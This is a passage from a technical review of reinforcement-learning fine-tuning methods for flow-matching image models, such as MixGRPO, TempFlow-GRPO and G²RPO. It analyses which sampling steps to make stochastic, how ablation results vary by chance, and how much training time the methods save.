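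The ablation on GenEval is consistent with this explanation. After 1,200 training steps, the weights alone raised Flow-GRPO's score from 0.82 to 0.92. Branching added about 5% and seed groups about 2%. Much of TempFlow-GRPO's improvement therefore comes from the weights, which do not require confining the noise.

The main results for SD3.5-M on GenEval were:

| Method | Training steps | GenEval |
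|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.63 |
| Flow-GRPO | 3,800 | 0.88 |
| Flow-GRPO | 5,600 | 0.95 |
| TempFlow-GRPO | about 2,000 | 0.95 |
| TempFlow-GRPO | 3,800 | 0.97 |

On PickScore, the final score was about 1.7% higher than Flow-GRPO's. The lead fell to about 1.0% when Flow-GRPO was changed to compute the standard deviation separately for each prompt.

Comparing the methods by number of training steps favours TempFlow-GRPO, because each of its training steps includes more sampling. With ten sampling steps, a branch at the first step needs nine more to finish, a branch at the second needs eight, and so on. The total is 45 sampling steps for each image in the group, 4.5 times the ten in Flow-GRPO. The weight update takes the same amount of compute in both methods. *TempFlow-GRPO* also plots rewards against training time, and the method still learns faster by that measure. At higher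 resolutions, it reaches Flow-GRPO's final score in a third to a half of the time.

### G²RPO and the value of a single random step

*G²RPO* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work on fine-grained GRPO mentioned in the previous section, also makes one step random at a time. It trains FLUX.1-dev with 16 sampling steps, and the first eight take turns as the random step within each iteration. All 12 images in a group start from the same noise, so they share the noisy image x_k at which they branch.

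This also simplifies the update. All 12 branches have the same input x_k, so the trainer needs to compute the velocity there only once. Right after a rollout, the gradient at that step depends on the group only through the average of each image's advantage times its noise, (1/G) Σ_i A_i ε_i. The linear example used the same average to estimate a step's effect.

The second part of the method deals with an error in the reward. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the number of steps used to finish a branch affects fine detail and therefore the score, sometimes enough to change the ranking within a group. They finish each branch three times, using every remaining step, every second one or every third one. They then compute the advantages separately for each version and add them, so the result depends less on any one step size.

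They report results with and without this addition, so a single random step can be compared with MixGRPO's window. All the runs below lasted 300 iterations.

| Training reward | Method | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 | DanceGRPO | 0.353 | 0.375 | 0.228 | 1.233 | 3.548 |
| HPS-v2.1 | MixGRPO | 0.378 | 0.358 | 0.225 | 1.266 | 3.421 |
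| HPS-v2.1 | Single random step | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.228 | 1.286 | 3.469 |
| HPS-v2.1 | Full G²RPO | 0.385 | 0.355 | 0.229 | 1.313 | 3.487 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score | DanceGRPO | 0.331 | 0.389 | 0.227 | 1.128 | 3.569 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score | MixGRPO | 0.363 | 0.399 | 0.230 | 1.436 | 3.661 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score | Single random step | 0.372 | 0.395 | 0.234 | 1.421 | 3.688 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score | Full G²RPO | 0.376 | 0.406 | 0.235 | 1.483 | 3.783 |

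In the linear example, going from four random steps to one doubles the correlation between a step's noise and the reward, but the measured benefit is small and inconsistent. When HPS-v2.1 is the only reward, training with a single random step scores 0.376 on it, compared with 0.378 for MixGRPO. With both rewards, the single random step beats MixGRPO on HPS-v2.1, PickScore and UnifiedReward but does worse on the CLIP score and ImageReward. Finishing each branch with several step sizes then improves all five scores in both settings.

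G²RPO and MixGRPO both do much better than DanceGRPO on the training reward, HPS-v2.1, so reducing the number of random steps from all to a few seems to matter more than reducing it from four to one. Comparing G²RPO with MixGRPO doesn't isolate the effect of credit, though, because G²RPO trains eight different steps in every iteration and MixGRPO trains only four neighbouring ones. That difference could hide an effect of credit or be mistaken for one.

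### Measuring the gain from each step

Savani and colleagues show that each step can receive its own credit without confining randomness to some of the steps. In their method, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, every step is stochastic and trained. For each noisy image x_t on a trajectory, they complete a copy in five short deterministic steps and score the result, r_t. A step's credit is its gain, the score after the step minus the score before it. The gains along a trajectory add up to the total change in score from the starting noise to the finished image.

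In the linear example, completing an image deterministically sets all later noise to zero. The score after step k is then ε_1 + … + ε_k, and the gain from that step is exactly ε_k, so the correlation between noise and credit is 1 even with 25 random steps. The trained trajectory also has no deterministic steps for the trainer to omit from the gradient.

The method is exact only if the completed copy's score equals the average reward of continuing with noise. The gain then measures the step's full contribution, including its effect on later steps. In general the two differ. In the one-dimensional example with a = 0.7, a value one standard deviation above the mean at t = 0.9 finishes at 1 if sampling continues without noise, but at 0.58 on average if it continues with noise, because the later noise partly erases the early deviation. The gains would give the early steps credit for 1, and the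 later steps would show an average loss of 0.42 that their own noise did not cause.

*Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* also uses the difference between deterministic completions as a step's reward. It treats a completion as an average over the possible noisy continuations, on the grounds that both samplers have the same marginals. This does not follow, as the example above shows, because the marginals match across all trajectories together and need not match across those that continue from a particular noisy image.

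The same paper adds a correction for delayed effects. At turning points, where the local change in reward switches direction to match the overall change along the trajectory, it replaces the step's immediate gain with a longer-term reward. Savani and colleagues tried a more conventional correction that gives each step a discounted share of later gains, but it brought no significant improvement. Delayed effects may be small in their setting, or the noise the correction adds may offset the benefit of reducing bias.

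Savani and colleagues normalise the gains by one standard deviation for all steps and images together, so steps with small gains keep small advantages. When they normalised each step separately, the model reached a similar final reward but learned more slowly. This agrees with the explanation of TempFlow-GRPO's weights, since separate normalisation makes minor steps count as much as important ones.

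When SD3.5-M was trained on PickScore and evaluated on GenEval, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO and Flow-GRPO both scored 0.60 without guidance. With guidance, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO scored 0.71 and Flow-GRPO scored 0.68. After 400 GPU hours of training on GenEval itself, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO reached 0.87, compared with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. This is evidence that Stepwise-Flow-GRPO learns faster, but not that it reaches a higher final score, because Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 in the longer run that Liu and colleagues reported.

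The extra scoring takes much more computation, because with ten sampling steps the completions add 50 steps per image. Savani and colleagues put the generation time at 1.8 to 2.4 times that of Flow-GRPO, although their timings for ImageReward are 29.8 and 7.9 seconds, a ratio of 3.8. The completions can run in parallel, and the method still converged 20% to 40% faster in total time. Two Flow-GRPO baselines diverged, one on a reward that combined text rendering with PickScore and one on UnifiedReward. Better credit may have prevented this in Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, but the baseline settings may also have been poorly suited to those rewards.

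### What branching estimates

Reward Score Matching (Lee et al.) describes these methods in a common framework. It defines the value V_t(x) as the expected reward if sampling continues from the noisy image x. With a KL penalty of weight α, the best score for the fine-tuned model is the pretrained score plus ∇V_t/α. Many training methods can then be described as estimating ∇V_t and moving the network towards the resulting score.

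GRPO estimates this gradient without differentiating the reward. At a given noisy image, it draws K noise samples, completes an image from each, and averages reward times noise. If noise in some direction tends to come with a higher reward, the value rises in that direction. Stein's identity makes this precise: for a smooth function f and Gaussian ε, E[f(x + σε)·ε] = σ·E[∇f(x + σε)]. Lee and colleagues use it to prove that the estimate from complete rollouts is unbiased.

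Their result is compatible with the bias derived above. In the two-step example, the reward after the first step is f(x') = θx'. Its gradient with respect to x' is θ, which matches the window estimate, so the estimate is correct at the step where the sampler adds noise. It is wrong as the gradient for the whole sampler because the second step also depends on θ.

In this framework, branching means continuing each noisy image in K > 1 ways. Ordinary GRPO uses K = 1, and TempFlow-GRPO uses K = 6. If the continuations are independent, a larger K reduces the variance of the estimate in proportion to 1/K without changing what is being estimated. Making the other steps deterministic is a separate change, and it alters the value function. TempFlow-GRPO and G²RPO make both changes at once, so we cannot tell from their results how much each contributes.

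Lee and colleagues compared the two changes in a two-dimensional problem whose exact value gradient they could calculate. For a fixed number of samples, how they divided the branches among stages made little difference. Making the other steps deterministic reduced the error for the same amount of computation, because it made the value function easier to predict. They caution that part of this benefit comes from changing the problem. Subtracting the average reward, as GRPO already does, also reduced the error, with no extra computation.

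With a fixed budget, more branches per noisy image still means fewer noisy images. The two-dimensional test does not include this trade-off, but TempFlow-GRPO's experiments with different numbers of starting noises do. Lee and colleagues also tested how to allocate samples across steps, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 sampling steps. Using many branches at a few steps and none at the rest raised the reward more efficiently than using one sample at every step, and gave a better balance between reward and distance from the original model.

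They then redesigned TempFlow-GRPO itself. The original method uses small weights and heavy clipping to control the late steps, which have the noisiest estimates. The redesign makes clipping comparable across steps and gives more branches to the steps whose estimates benefit most. It drops one late step because its updates remained too noisy. On an aesthetic score, this version learned faster than the original with a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

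The redesign reached 0.97 on GenEval with an estimated fifth of TempFlow-GRPO's training compute. Lee and colleagues reconstructed the baseline's curve from a published figure instead of rerunning it, so the factor of five is only a rough estimate. Extra branches helped at late steps for the aesthetic score and at early steps for GenEval, so the best allocation also depended on the reward.

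## Which steps should be random

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the best allocation of branches depended on the reward, and the best window position may too. The window's position also limits which pictures a group can contain.

### What noise can change at each stage

Early steps set an image's layout and content, and late ones refine its texture. A simplified example with two independent features shows how this limits what noise can change. The coarse feature, such as the balance of light between sky and ground, has a standard deviation of 10 across images, and the fine feature, such as paper grain, has a standard deviation of 0.1. In real images, large-scale features also vary much more than fine ones. The starting noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both features, so at t = 0.5 the coarse feature is ten times as strong as the noise and the fine feature is only a tenth as strong.

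Suppose a group shares its starting noise and the sampler adds noise only between t_a and t_b. For a Gaussian feature with standard deviation s and Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the group shows this share of the feature's natural variance:

1 − ((s² + r_b²)/(s² + r_a²))^(a²/2), with r = t/(1 − t).

With MixGRPO's 25 steps, time shift of 3 and a = 0.7, the formula gives:

| Window | Iterations at this position | Coarse feature | Fine feature |
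|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 2–5 | 26–50 | 53% | 58% |
| Steps 6–9 | 126–150 | 15% | 33% |
| Steps 12–15 | 276–300 | 2% | 27% |
| Steps 22–25 | Not reached in 300 iterations | 0.1% | 58% |

Noise added early changes both the coarse and the fine feature, while noise added late changes only the fine one. The coarse feature is nearly settled by step 12, halfway through the steps, although t is still 0.79 at that point.

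Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *E-GRPO*, show the same effect in FLUX.1-dev. They sampled with 16 steps and added noise at only one of them. Noise at step 2 produced clearly different pictures, but by step 6 the results were hard to tell apart. The differences in reward from late noise were about as small as those from adding 10% random noise to a finished image.

### What a window puts out of reach

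Because a group shares its starting noise, a late window cannot correct a poor composition. If the prompt is for two lighthouses and the window covers steps 12 to 15, each of the 12 pictures may show only one. Their rewards still differ, perhaps because of the brushwork, so training reinforces the better brushwork but gives the model no signal about the missing lighthouse.

Another group with the same prompt may show two lighthouses, but this doesn't help, because GRPO never compares pictures across groups.

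Exploration over the whole run is broader, because the window can move. *MixGRPO* compares three ways of placing it. A frozen window stays on the first four steps, a random window takes a new position at each iteration, and a progressive window moves from early to late steps. Over 300 iterations with a four-step window, they distribute training as follows, assuming that the random window chooses all positions equally often:

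| Window | Iterations that train step 4 | Step 12 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | about 55 | about 55 | about 55 |
| Progressive | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The frozen window varies the layout in every iteration. Details vary too, because they depend on the layout, but training never compares different details for the same layout. The random window eventually allows exploration at every step, but only briefly at each.

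*MixGRPO* presents the progressive window as a curriculum in which the model learns global structure before it refines details. But the window doesn't return to the early steps. Later updates can still change the layout through the shared weights, and by then the pictures in a group differ too little in layout for training to correct any damage.

### The exponential-decay schedule

The progressive window normally uses a constant interval τ. *MixGRPO* also tests a schedule that shortens the stay at late positions, to avoid excessive optimisation where there is little left to explore:

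τ(l) = τ_0·exp(−k·max(l − λ, 0)).

Here l is the number of sampling steps before the window, τ_0 is the initial interval, k is the decay rate, and λ is the position after which decay begins. The paper sets τ_0 = 20, k = 0.1 and λ = 13.

With these values, the decay hardly takes effect. The window needs 260 iterations to reach l = 13, and the first shortened interval, of about 18 iterations, begins after iteration 280 of 300. The description of the ablation gives an initial interval of 25 instead. With that interval, the window would only reach l = 11 and the decay would never begin. The exponential-decay run is therefore almost a repeat of a run with constant τ, and the difference between their results gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance.

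### MixGRPO's comparison of the three windows

The main ablation trains FLUX.1-dev on all four scores in the table, so none of them is an independent check of image quality.

| Window | HPS-v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.354 | 0.234 | 1.580 | 3.403 |
| Random | 0.365 | 0.237 | 1.513 | 3.388 |
| Progressive, linear decay of τ | 0.365 | 0.235 | 1.566 | 3.382 |
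| Progressive, exponential decay of τ | 0.360 | 0.239 | 1.632 | 3.416 |
| Progressive, constant τ = 25 | 0.367 | 0.237 | 1.629 | 3.418 |

The frozen window scores higher than the random one on ImageReward and UnifiedReward but lower on HPS-v2.1 and PickScore. The constant progressive window matches or beats both on every score. It leads the frozen window by 0.049 on ImageReward, which is less than the range of 0.066 among the three progressive schedules.

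The tables in *MixGRPO* report no repeated runs or error margins, but they contain some evidence about chance variation. The exponential-decay run differs from the constant run with τ = 20 by 0.006 on HPS-v2.1 and 0.022 on ImageReward. The paper also gives different ImageReward scores for the same setting in different places: 1.547 in the main text and 1.624 in the supplement for a window of six steps, 1.588 and 1.618 for two steps, and 1.528 and 1.578 for a faster variant of the method. The HPS-v2.1 and PickScore values for six steps are identical in both places, so that discrepancy may come from a second evaluation or a copying error rather than a second training run. Whatever the cause, a single difference of less than about 0.08 on ImageReward is weak evidence.

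The supplement repeats the comparison with prompts from HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, the datasets used to train HPS v2 and PickScore, respectively. Each cell gives the HPS-v2.1 score followed by the ImageReward score. The progressive window uses constant τ.

| Training prompts | Test prompts | Frozen | Random | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | HPDv2 | 0.354 / 1.580 | 0.365 / 1.513 | 0.367 / 1.629 |
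| HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic | 0.352 / 1.539 | 0.361 / 1.512 | 0.366 / 1.622 |
| Pick-a-Pic | Pick-a-Pic | 0.346 / 1.601 | 0.349 / 1.524 | 0.365 / 1.618 |
| Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | 0.351 / 1.587 | 0.343 / 1.530 | 0.359 / 1.601 |

The four rows presumably come from two training runs per window, each tested on both sets. In both runs, the progressive window beats the random one on ImageReward by a fairly large margin, 0.116 and 0.094 on prompts from the training dataset. It also beats the frozen window on HPS-v2.1 by 0.013 and 0.019, two to three times the gap between the near-identical schedules. These differences reasonably support the progressive window. Its lead over the frozen window on ImageReward is less certain, because it falls to 0.017 in the second training run. The random window's advantage over the frozen one on HPS-v2.1 also shrinks, and reverses in the last row.

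The comparison may still be biased toward the progressive window, because *MixGRPO* reports results for several intervals and strides and adopts the best overall, while the frozen and random windows have no such settings to tune.

### Interval, stride and window size

The same default run, with τ = 25, s = 1 and w = 4, appears in each of the other ablations on HPDv2. If that run scored well by chance, every alternative would look worse than it is. Changing the interval or the stride also changes which steps the window covers in 300 iterations. The coverage below follows from the published pseudocode.

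| Setting | Steps covered | HPS-v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 15 | 1–23 | 0.366 | 0.237 | 1.509 | 3.403 |
| τ = 20 | 1–18 | 0.366 | 0.238 | 1.610 | 3.411 |
| Default | 1–15 | 0.367 | 0.237 | 1.629 | 3.418 |
| τ = 30 | 1–13 | 0.350 | 0.229 | 1.589 | 3.385 |
| s = 2 | 1–25 | 0.357 | 0.236 | 1.575 | 3.391 |
| s = 3 | 1–25 | 0.370 | 0.236 | 1.578 | 3.404 |
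| s = 4 | 1–25 | 0.368 | 0.238 | 1.575 | 3.407 |

An interval of τ = 25 gives the best overall result, and τ = 30 is worse on all four scores. *MixGRPO* attributes the drop to over-optimisation when the window stays too long in one place. This explanation is doubtful because the frozen window, which stays in place for the whole run, beats τ = 30 on HPS-v2.1, PickScore and UnifiedReward and trails it by only 0.009 on ImageReward.

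With Pick-a-Pic prompts used for both training and testing, the four intervals score between 1.609 and 1.618 on ImageReward, so the low score for τ = 15 on HPDv2 doesn't recur. An interval of 30 again scores lower than 25 on HPS-v2.1 (0.355 against 0.365). This is some evidence against 30, but there is little evidence for choosing exactly 25.

A stride of 1 has the highest ImageReward in both training runs, while a stride of 3 has the highest HPS-v2.1 on the prompts from the training dataset. *MixGRPO* attributes the benefit of small strides to the overlap between successive windows. Larger strides also shift training towards the end of sampling. With s = 4, the window reaches the last four steps after 150 iterations and stays there for the remaining 150. That run still scores 0.368 on HPS-v2.1 and 1.575 on ImageReward, and its ImageReward is about the same as that of the frozen early window.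 The first half of the run may have produced most of the gain, but 150 iterations of training on the last steps evidently didn't undo it.

For the window size, the HPDv2 results are:

| Window size w | HPS-v2.1, main text | HPS-v2.1, supplement | ImageReward, main text | ImageReward, supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not reported | 0.359 | not reported | 1.571 |
| 2 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 1.588 | 1.618 |
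| 4 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 1.629 | 1.629 |
| 6 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 1.547 | 1.624 |

The data don't establish a best window size between two and six steps. The main text suggests that a six-step window harms ImageReward, whereas the supplement shows almost no difference between four and six. A one-step window is consistently worse than a four-step window in the cross-dataset tests. When the model trains on HPDv2 and generates images for Pick-a-Pic prompts, its ImageReward is 1.445 with one step and 1.623 with four. But the one-step window trains only a quarter as many steps over the run, so this result doesn't show that one random step gives a worse learning signal.

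### Whether early steps matter most

*MixGRPO* argues that early steps offer the largest gains because their noise changes the picture most. The paper's results support this. Using the trained model for the first 20% of steps and the original model for the rest produced about half of the total gain on both HPS-v2.1 and ImageReward. Using the trained model for the first 40% produced 87% of the gain on ImageReward. However, if this model came from the usual 300-iteration run, the window of random steps never reached the last ten sampling steps, so a small gain there is unsurprising.

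In the same paper, however, the early steps were not always the best ones to train. When DanceGRPO added noise at every step and trained four chosen at random, ImageReward was 1.335. Training the first four instead lowered ImageReward to 1.235, although it raised PickScore from 0.225 to 0.229.

Zhang and colleagues tested early and late steps directly, with 16 sampling steps and HPS-v2.1 as the only reward:

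| Trained steps | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev before training | 0.311 | 0.388 | 0.231 | 1.089 |
| First 4 | 0.370 | 0.348 | 0.231 | 1.252 |
| First 8 | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.232 | 1.324 |
| Last 8 | 0.357 | 0.381 | 0.231 | 1.250 |
| All 16 | 0.366 | 0.359 | 0.231 | 1.169 |

The first eight steps give the best HPS-v2.1, but that row probably includes the benefit of merging steps, because its four scores are identical to those of the full E-GRPO method, which also merges some steps. It is fairer to compare the first four steps with the last eight. The first four give a higher HPS-v2.1 with half as much training per iteration.

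In Zhang and colleagues' table, training only the last eight steps gives most of the HPS-v2.1 gain from training all 16, and a higher ImageReward score, although they describe the result as a dramatic drop. Training the late steps can therefore raise rewards even though the pictures in a group look similar, partly because the advantage calculation scales up small differences in reward. The low ImageReward score from training all 16 steps suggests that training fewer steps may help, whichever steps they are.

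Speech models provide further evidence, with the same ambiguity. Wang, Tian and colleagues (*FLOWSE-GRPO*, 2026) trained a flow-matching model that removes noise from speech recordings. They used seven to ten sampling steps and made two consecutive ones stochastic, starting at step 1, 2 or 3. The reward rose faster than when they trained all ten steps. They did not test a late window or two steps chosen at random, so the improvement could come from training early steps or from training fewer steps.

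The same group used a two-step early window for text-to-speech in *FlowTTS-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). For CosyVoice 3.0, an open speech model, a measure of similarity to the target speaker rose from 0.830 to 0.859 on Chinese test sentences. The paper doesn't compare window positions, and in its shortest rollouts, which have five steps, a window that starts at step 3 isn't clearly early. The results therefore show that the design works for speech, but not which steps matter most.

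*Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) trains only the first 40% of steps in a diffusion model and reports strong rewards without a loss of visual fidelity. *iADD* (2026) argues theoretically that spreading a fixed number of trained steps over the whole trajectory changes the finished image more than training only late steps, assuming that changes at early steps have larger effects on the image. A larger change is not necessarily an improvement, however. *iADD* recommends starting with a small set of steps and gradually adding more, which would keep the early steps in training after a progressive window would have moved past them.

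### Dependence on the reward and the stage of training

Different rewards may depend on different steps, which would help explain the mixed results. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Timestep Weighting*, tested this on a small CIFAR-10 model that generates 32-pixel images. Their method trains on mixtures of finished images and noise, so it doesn't need stochastic sampling steps, and they can change the emphasis on each noise level without changing how the model generates images. In the convention used here, they weight the loss at time t in proportion to t^(2(1 − α)), so a smaller α puts more emphasis on noisy times.

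Rewards for showing a car mostly worked best with strong emphasis on high noise. A reward for matching the edge statistics of a reference image worked best near α = 0, where the weight is t², which still emphasises noisy times but less strongly. A reward for resembling a handwritten seven also worked best near α = 0, although it concerns overall shape. Ma and colleagues suggest that the best weighting depends on the gap between the images the model already generates and those the reward scores highly, not just on what the reward measures.

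They also found that useful learning shifted towards medium and low noise as training progressed. A schedule that moved from high to low noise beat the best fixed weighting they tried on three rewards. This supports the order of MixGRPO's progressive window in a setting where late noise can't limit the differences between pictures in a group. But the evidence comes from a much smaller model and a different training objective, so developers can't use it to decide how fast to move a window in FLUX.1-dev.

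In *MixGRPO*, ImageReward scores are higher when training favors early steps, which fits this explanation. ImageReward scores depend partly on whether the picture matches the prompt, and content forms early. Random windows and large strides put more training on late steps, and both lower the ImageReward score. The explanation is tentative because HPS-v2.1 scores do not favor late steps as consistently.

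### Adaptive choice of steps

Zhang and colleagues choose steps by entropy, a measure of how spread out the possible next images are. For a Gaussian step with D coordinates, it is

h = (D/2)·log(2πe·σ_t²Δ).

A step's entropy depends only on its noise level and length, so it is the same for every prompt and does not change during training. Choosing high-entropy steps is therefore equivalent to choosing noisy or long steps from a fixed schedule.

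If a step's entropy is below a threshold, E-GRPO also merges it with the following steps until the combined step has enough noise. It then makes this long step stochastic and the others deterministic, and compares pictures only with others that had noise at the same merged step. The model scored 0.391 on HPS-v2.1 when the number of merged steps was adaptive, and 0.382, 0.374 and 0.337 when it was fixed at two, four and six. As calculated earlier, long stochastic steps leave more excess noise, which may explain part of the decline.

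For language models that generate text by diffusion, *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (2026) trains the steps where the model is most uncertain about its next output, as measured by entropy. This entropy depends on the model's own probabilities, so the selected steps can change with the text and during training. Flow-matching samplers with a fixed noise schedule have no equivalent quantity.

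For image models, the spread of rewards after a step is a more informative signal. Liu and colleagues' survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes two methods that use reward measurements. BranchGRPO adjusts the number of branches to the variance of rewards in each part of the trajectory. DenseGRPO estimates how much each step changes the reward and adds more noise where the change is large. Unlike a fixed window, both can respond to the prompt and the reward, but they need extra samples or reward evaluations. A large reward variance also isn't always useful for training, since some of it may come from errors in the reward model.

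Researchers have so far used model capability to choose prompts more than steps. *AdaGRPO* (Bu, Ling and colleagues, 2026) generates one deterministic image for each of several candidate prompts, keeps a moving average of the rewards, and trains on the prompt whose reward is closest to that average. In preliminary tests, training on the easiest prompts severely degraded the model, training on the hardest was barely better than choosing prompts at random, and training on those of medium difficulty worked best. *AdaGRPO* leaves the choice of steps to the underlying method, but the same idea might help to place the window of random steps, for example by keeping it early for prompts whose content the model still gets wrong.

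Choosing the stochastic step at random may suit robots better than images. *JKO-GRPO* (2026) makes one randomly chosen sampling step stochastic each time a robot policy generates a short sequence of actions. A robot typically needs many such sequences to complete a task, so a single attempt can explore at many different steps. An image model generates one picture per reward, so a group of images that share a window of stochastic steps explores only that part of the trajectory.

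## How much training time it saves

Each training iteration consists of a rollout and an update. The rollout takes one forward pass per sampling step and needs no gradients. The update runs the current network again at each trained step, then does a backward pass to compute the gradient. Papers therefore report a separate NFE for each part. MixGRPO's usual values per image are 25 for the rollout and 4 for the update.

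Mixed sampling directly saves training time in the update, where the trainer can skip the deterministic steps. It doesn't make the rollout faster by itself, because a deterministic step and a stochastic step each take one forward pass.

### Where the "nearly 50%" comes from

The main comparison in *MixGRPO* uses the FLUX.1-dev setup described earlier, with 32 GPUs and all four preference scores as rewards. MixGRPO-Flash is a variant with a shorter rollout.

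| Method | Rollout steps | Trained steps | Seconds per iteration | HPS-v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev before training | – | – | – | 0.313 | 0.227 | 1.088 | 3.370 |
| DanceGRPO | 25 | 14, random | 291 | 0.356 | 0.233 | 1.436 | 3.397 |
| DanceGRPO | 25 | 4, random | 150 | 0.334 | 0.225 | 1.335 | 3.374 |
| DanceGRPO | 25 | First 4 | 150 | 0.333 | 0.229 | 1.235 | 3.325 |
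| MixGRPO | 25 | 4, moving window | 151 | 0.367 | 0.237 | 1.629 | 3.418 |
| MixGRPO-Flash | 16 on average | 4, moving window | 112 | 0.358 | 0.236 | 1.528 | 3.407 |
| MixGRPO-Flash, frozen window | 8 | First 4 | 83 | 0.357 | 0.232 | 1.624 | 3.402 |

MixGRPO, which trains four steps, takes 48% less time per iteration than DanceGRPO with 14 trained steps. This is the "nearly 50%" in the paper's abstract. Over 300 iterations, training time falls from about 24 hours to 12.6. But DanceGRPO is just as fast when it also trains only four steps, so the whole saving comes from training fewer steps.

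*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had already made part of this saving by training on only some of the steps. It tested several subsets on an image version of HunyuanVideo, a video model. The first 30% of steps contributed disproportionately to the reward, but training only those gave worse results than training all of them. The paper settled on a random 60% of the steps, which *MixGRPO* counts as 14 of 25.

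Cutting DanceGRPO's trained steps further, from 14 to 4, lowers all four scores. Mixed sampling avoids this loss. When both methods train on four steps and take the same training time, MixGRPO scores 1.629 on ImageReward and DanceGRPO scores 1.335, although some of the difference may reflect overfitting to the rewards.

These two runs also train different steps, so a better comparison is between the runs that train only the first four. The frozen-window version of MixGRPO from the previous section scored 1.580 on ImageReward and 0.354 on HPS-v2.1, compared with 1.235 and 0.333 for DanceGRPO. The main difference is that DanceGRPO also adds noise at the other 21 steps. The two methods normally use different noise schedules too, and DanceGRPO's constant noise is weak early in sampling, so mixed sampling may not explain the whole gap.

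The size of the improvement also varies between experiments. With HPS-v2.1 as the only reward, *MixGRPO* reports an ImageReward of 1.396 for its method and 1.141 for DanceGRPO, a lead of 0.255. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison with the same training reward, described earlier, MixGRPO led by only 0.033.

### A cost model

The two DanceGRPO runs with random steps differ by ten trained steps and 141 seconds, so each trained step takes about 14.1 seconds. Four trained steps then take about 56 seconds, which leaves about 94 seconds for a 25-step rollout, or 3.75 seconds per sampling step. If other costs are negligible, an iteration with N rollout steps and K trained steps takes

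time ≈ 3.75·N + 14.1·K seconds.

A trained step takes almost four times as long as a rollout step. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, and large models often use gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by repeating the forward pass during the backward pass. With the original forward pass, this adds up to the time of about four forward passes, close to the measured ratio. The difference in time per step explains why MixGRPO cuts the total NFE per image by only 26%, from 39 to 29, but cuts the time by 48%.

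The model fits the 25-step runs by construction, but the two Flash runs provide a test:

| Run | Rollout, model | Update, model | Total, model | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO, 14 trained steps | 94 s | 197 s | 291 s | 291 s |
| MixGRPO | 94 s | 56 s | 150 s | 151 s |
| MixGRPO-Flash | 60 s | 56 s | 116 s | 112 s |
| MixGRPO-Flash, frozen window | 30 s | 56 s | 86 s | 83 s |

Both predictions are within 4% of the reported times. *MixGRPO* also measures sampling time directly, at 9.3 seconds per image with 25 steps and 3.8 seconds with 8. The difference works out to 3.9 seconds per step for a group of 12 images, close to the model's 3.75. However, the same measurements also imply a fixed 14 seconds per group, perhaps for decoding and scoring, and the iteration times are too short to include it. The rollout's share of a MixGRPO iteration is therefore uncertain, at 62% based on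 the model and 74% based on the direct measurements.

The rollout limits how much training time a smaller window can save. With 25 sampling steps, an iteration would take 94 seconds even if nothing were trained, so shrinking the window can save at most 68% of DanceGRPO's 291 seconds. Shrinking MixGRPO's window from four steps to two would save about 28 seconds per iteration, while shortening its rollout to eight steps would save about 64.

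The percentages also depend on the baseline. Training all 25 steps would take about 447 seconds according to the model. MixGRPO would save 66% of that time, but DanceGRPO with 14 trained steps would already save 35%.

*OP-GRPO* (2026) describes another way to reduce the computation spent on rollouts, by training again on trajectories from earlier iterations instead of discarding them.

### Shortening the rollout with DPM-Solver++

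Training computes no policy ratios for the steps after the window and uses only the finished image they produce, so the sampler can replace them with fewer, longer steps. *MixGRPO* does this with DPM-Solver++, a method for solving the deterministic sampling equation in few steps.

Like CPS, the solver works with the predicted clean image, x̂_0 = x_t − t·v. Let λ = log((1 − t)/t), which grows as the noise falls, and let h be the increase in λ over the step from t to t'. The update is

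x_{t'} = (t'/t)·x_t + (1 − t')·(1 − e^(−h))·D.

If D is the current prediction x̂_0, this is exactly an Euler step. The second-order version also uses the prediction from the previous step:

D = x̂_0 + (h / (2h_prev))·(x̂_0 − x̂_0,prev).

The extra term estimates how the prediction will change during the step. The sampler has already computed the previous prediction, so each step still takes one forward pass.

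In the one-dimensional example with data from N(0, 1), consider a sample at t = 0.8 that should finish at exactly 1. Four equal Euler steps take it to 0.794. Four steps with the second-order rule, using Euler for the first and last, take it to 0.930. Euler needs 12 steps to get about as close, at 0.927.

*MixGRPO* uses the solver only after the window. It argues that the window's noise amplifies any earlier numerical errors, which severely degrades the images and makes the rewards unreliable. The paper's solver ablations don't test this claim, because they don't include a run with faster steps before the window. Another reason to be cautious about faster steps there is that their errors change the noisy images on which the network trains, while errors after the window affect only the images that the reward models score. The second-order rule also relies on a smooth path, so the noisy steps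 cannot use it.

For the steps before the window, developers can instead use Flow-GRPO-Fast's saving and compute them once for the whole group.

### The speedup formula

Let r be the fraction of the steps after the window that the solver keeps. If l steps come before a window of w steps, the rollout takes

l + w + (T − l − w)·r

steps instead of T. For a frozen window l is 0, so the rollout is faster by a factor of

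S = T / (w + (T − w)·r).

With T = 25 and w = 4, the frozen version of Flash keeps four of the 21 later steps. Its rollout has eight steps instead of 25 and is about 3.1 times as fast.

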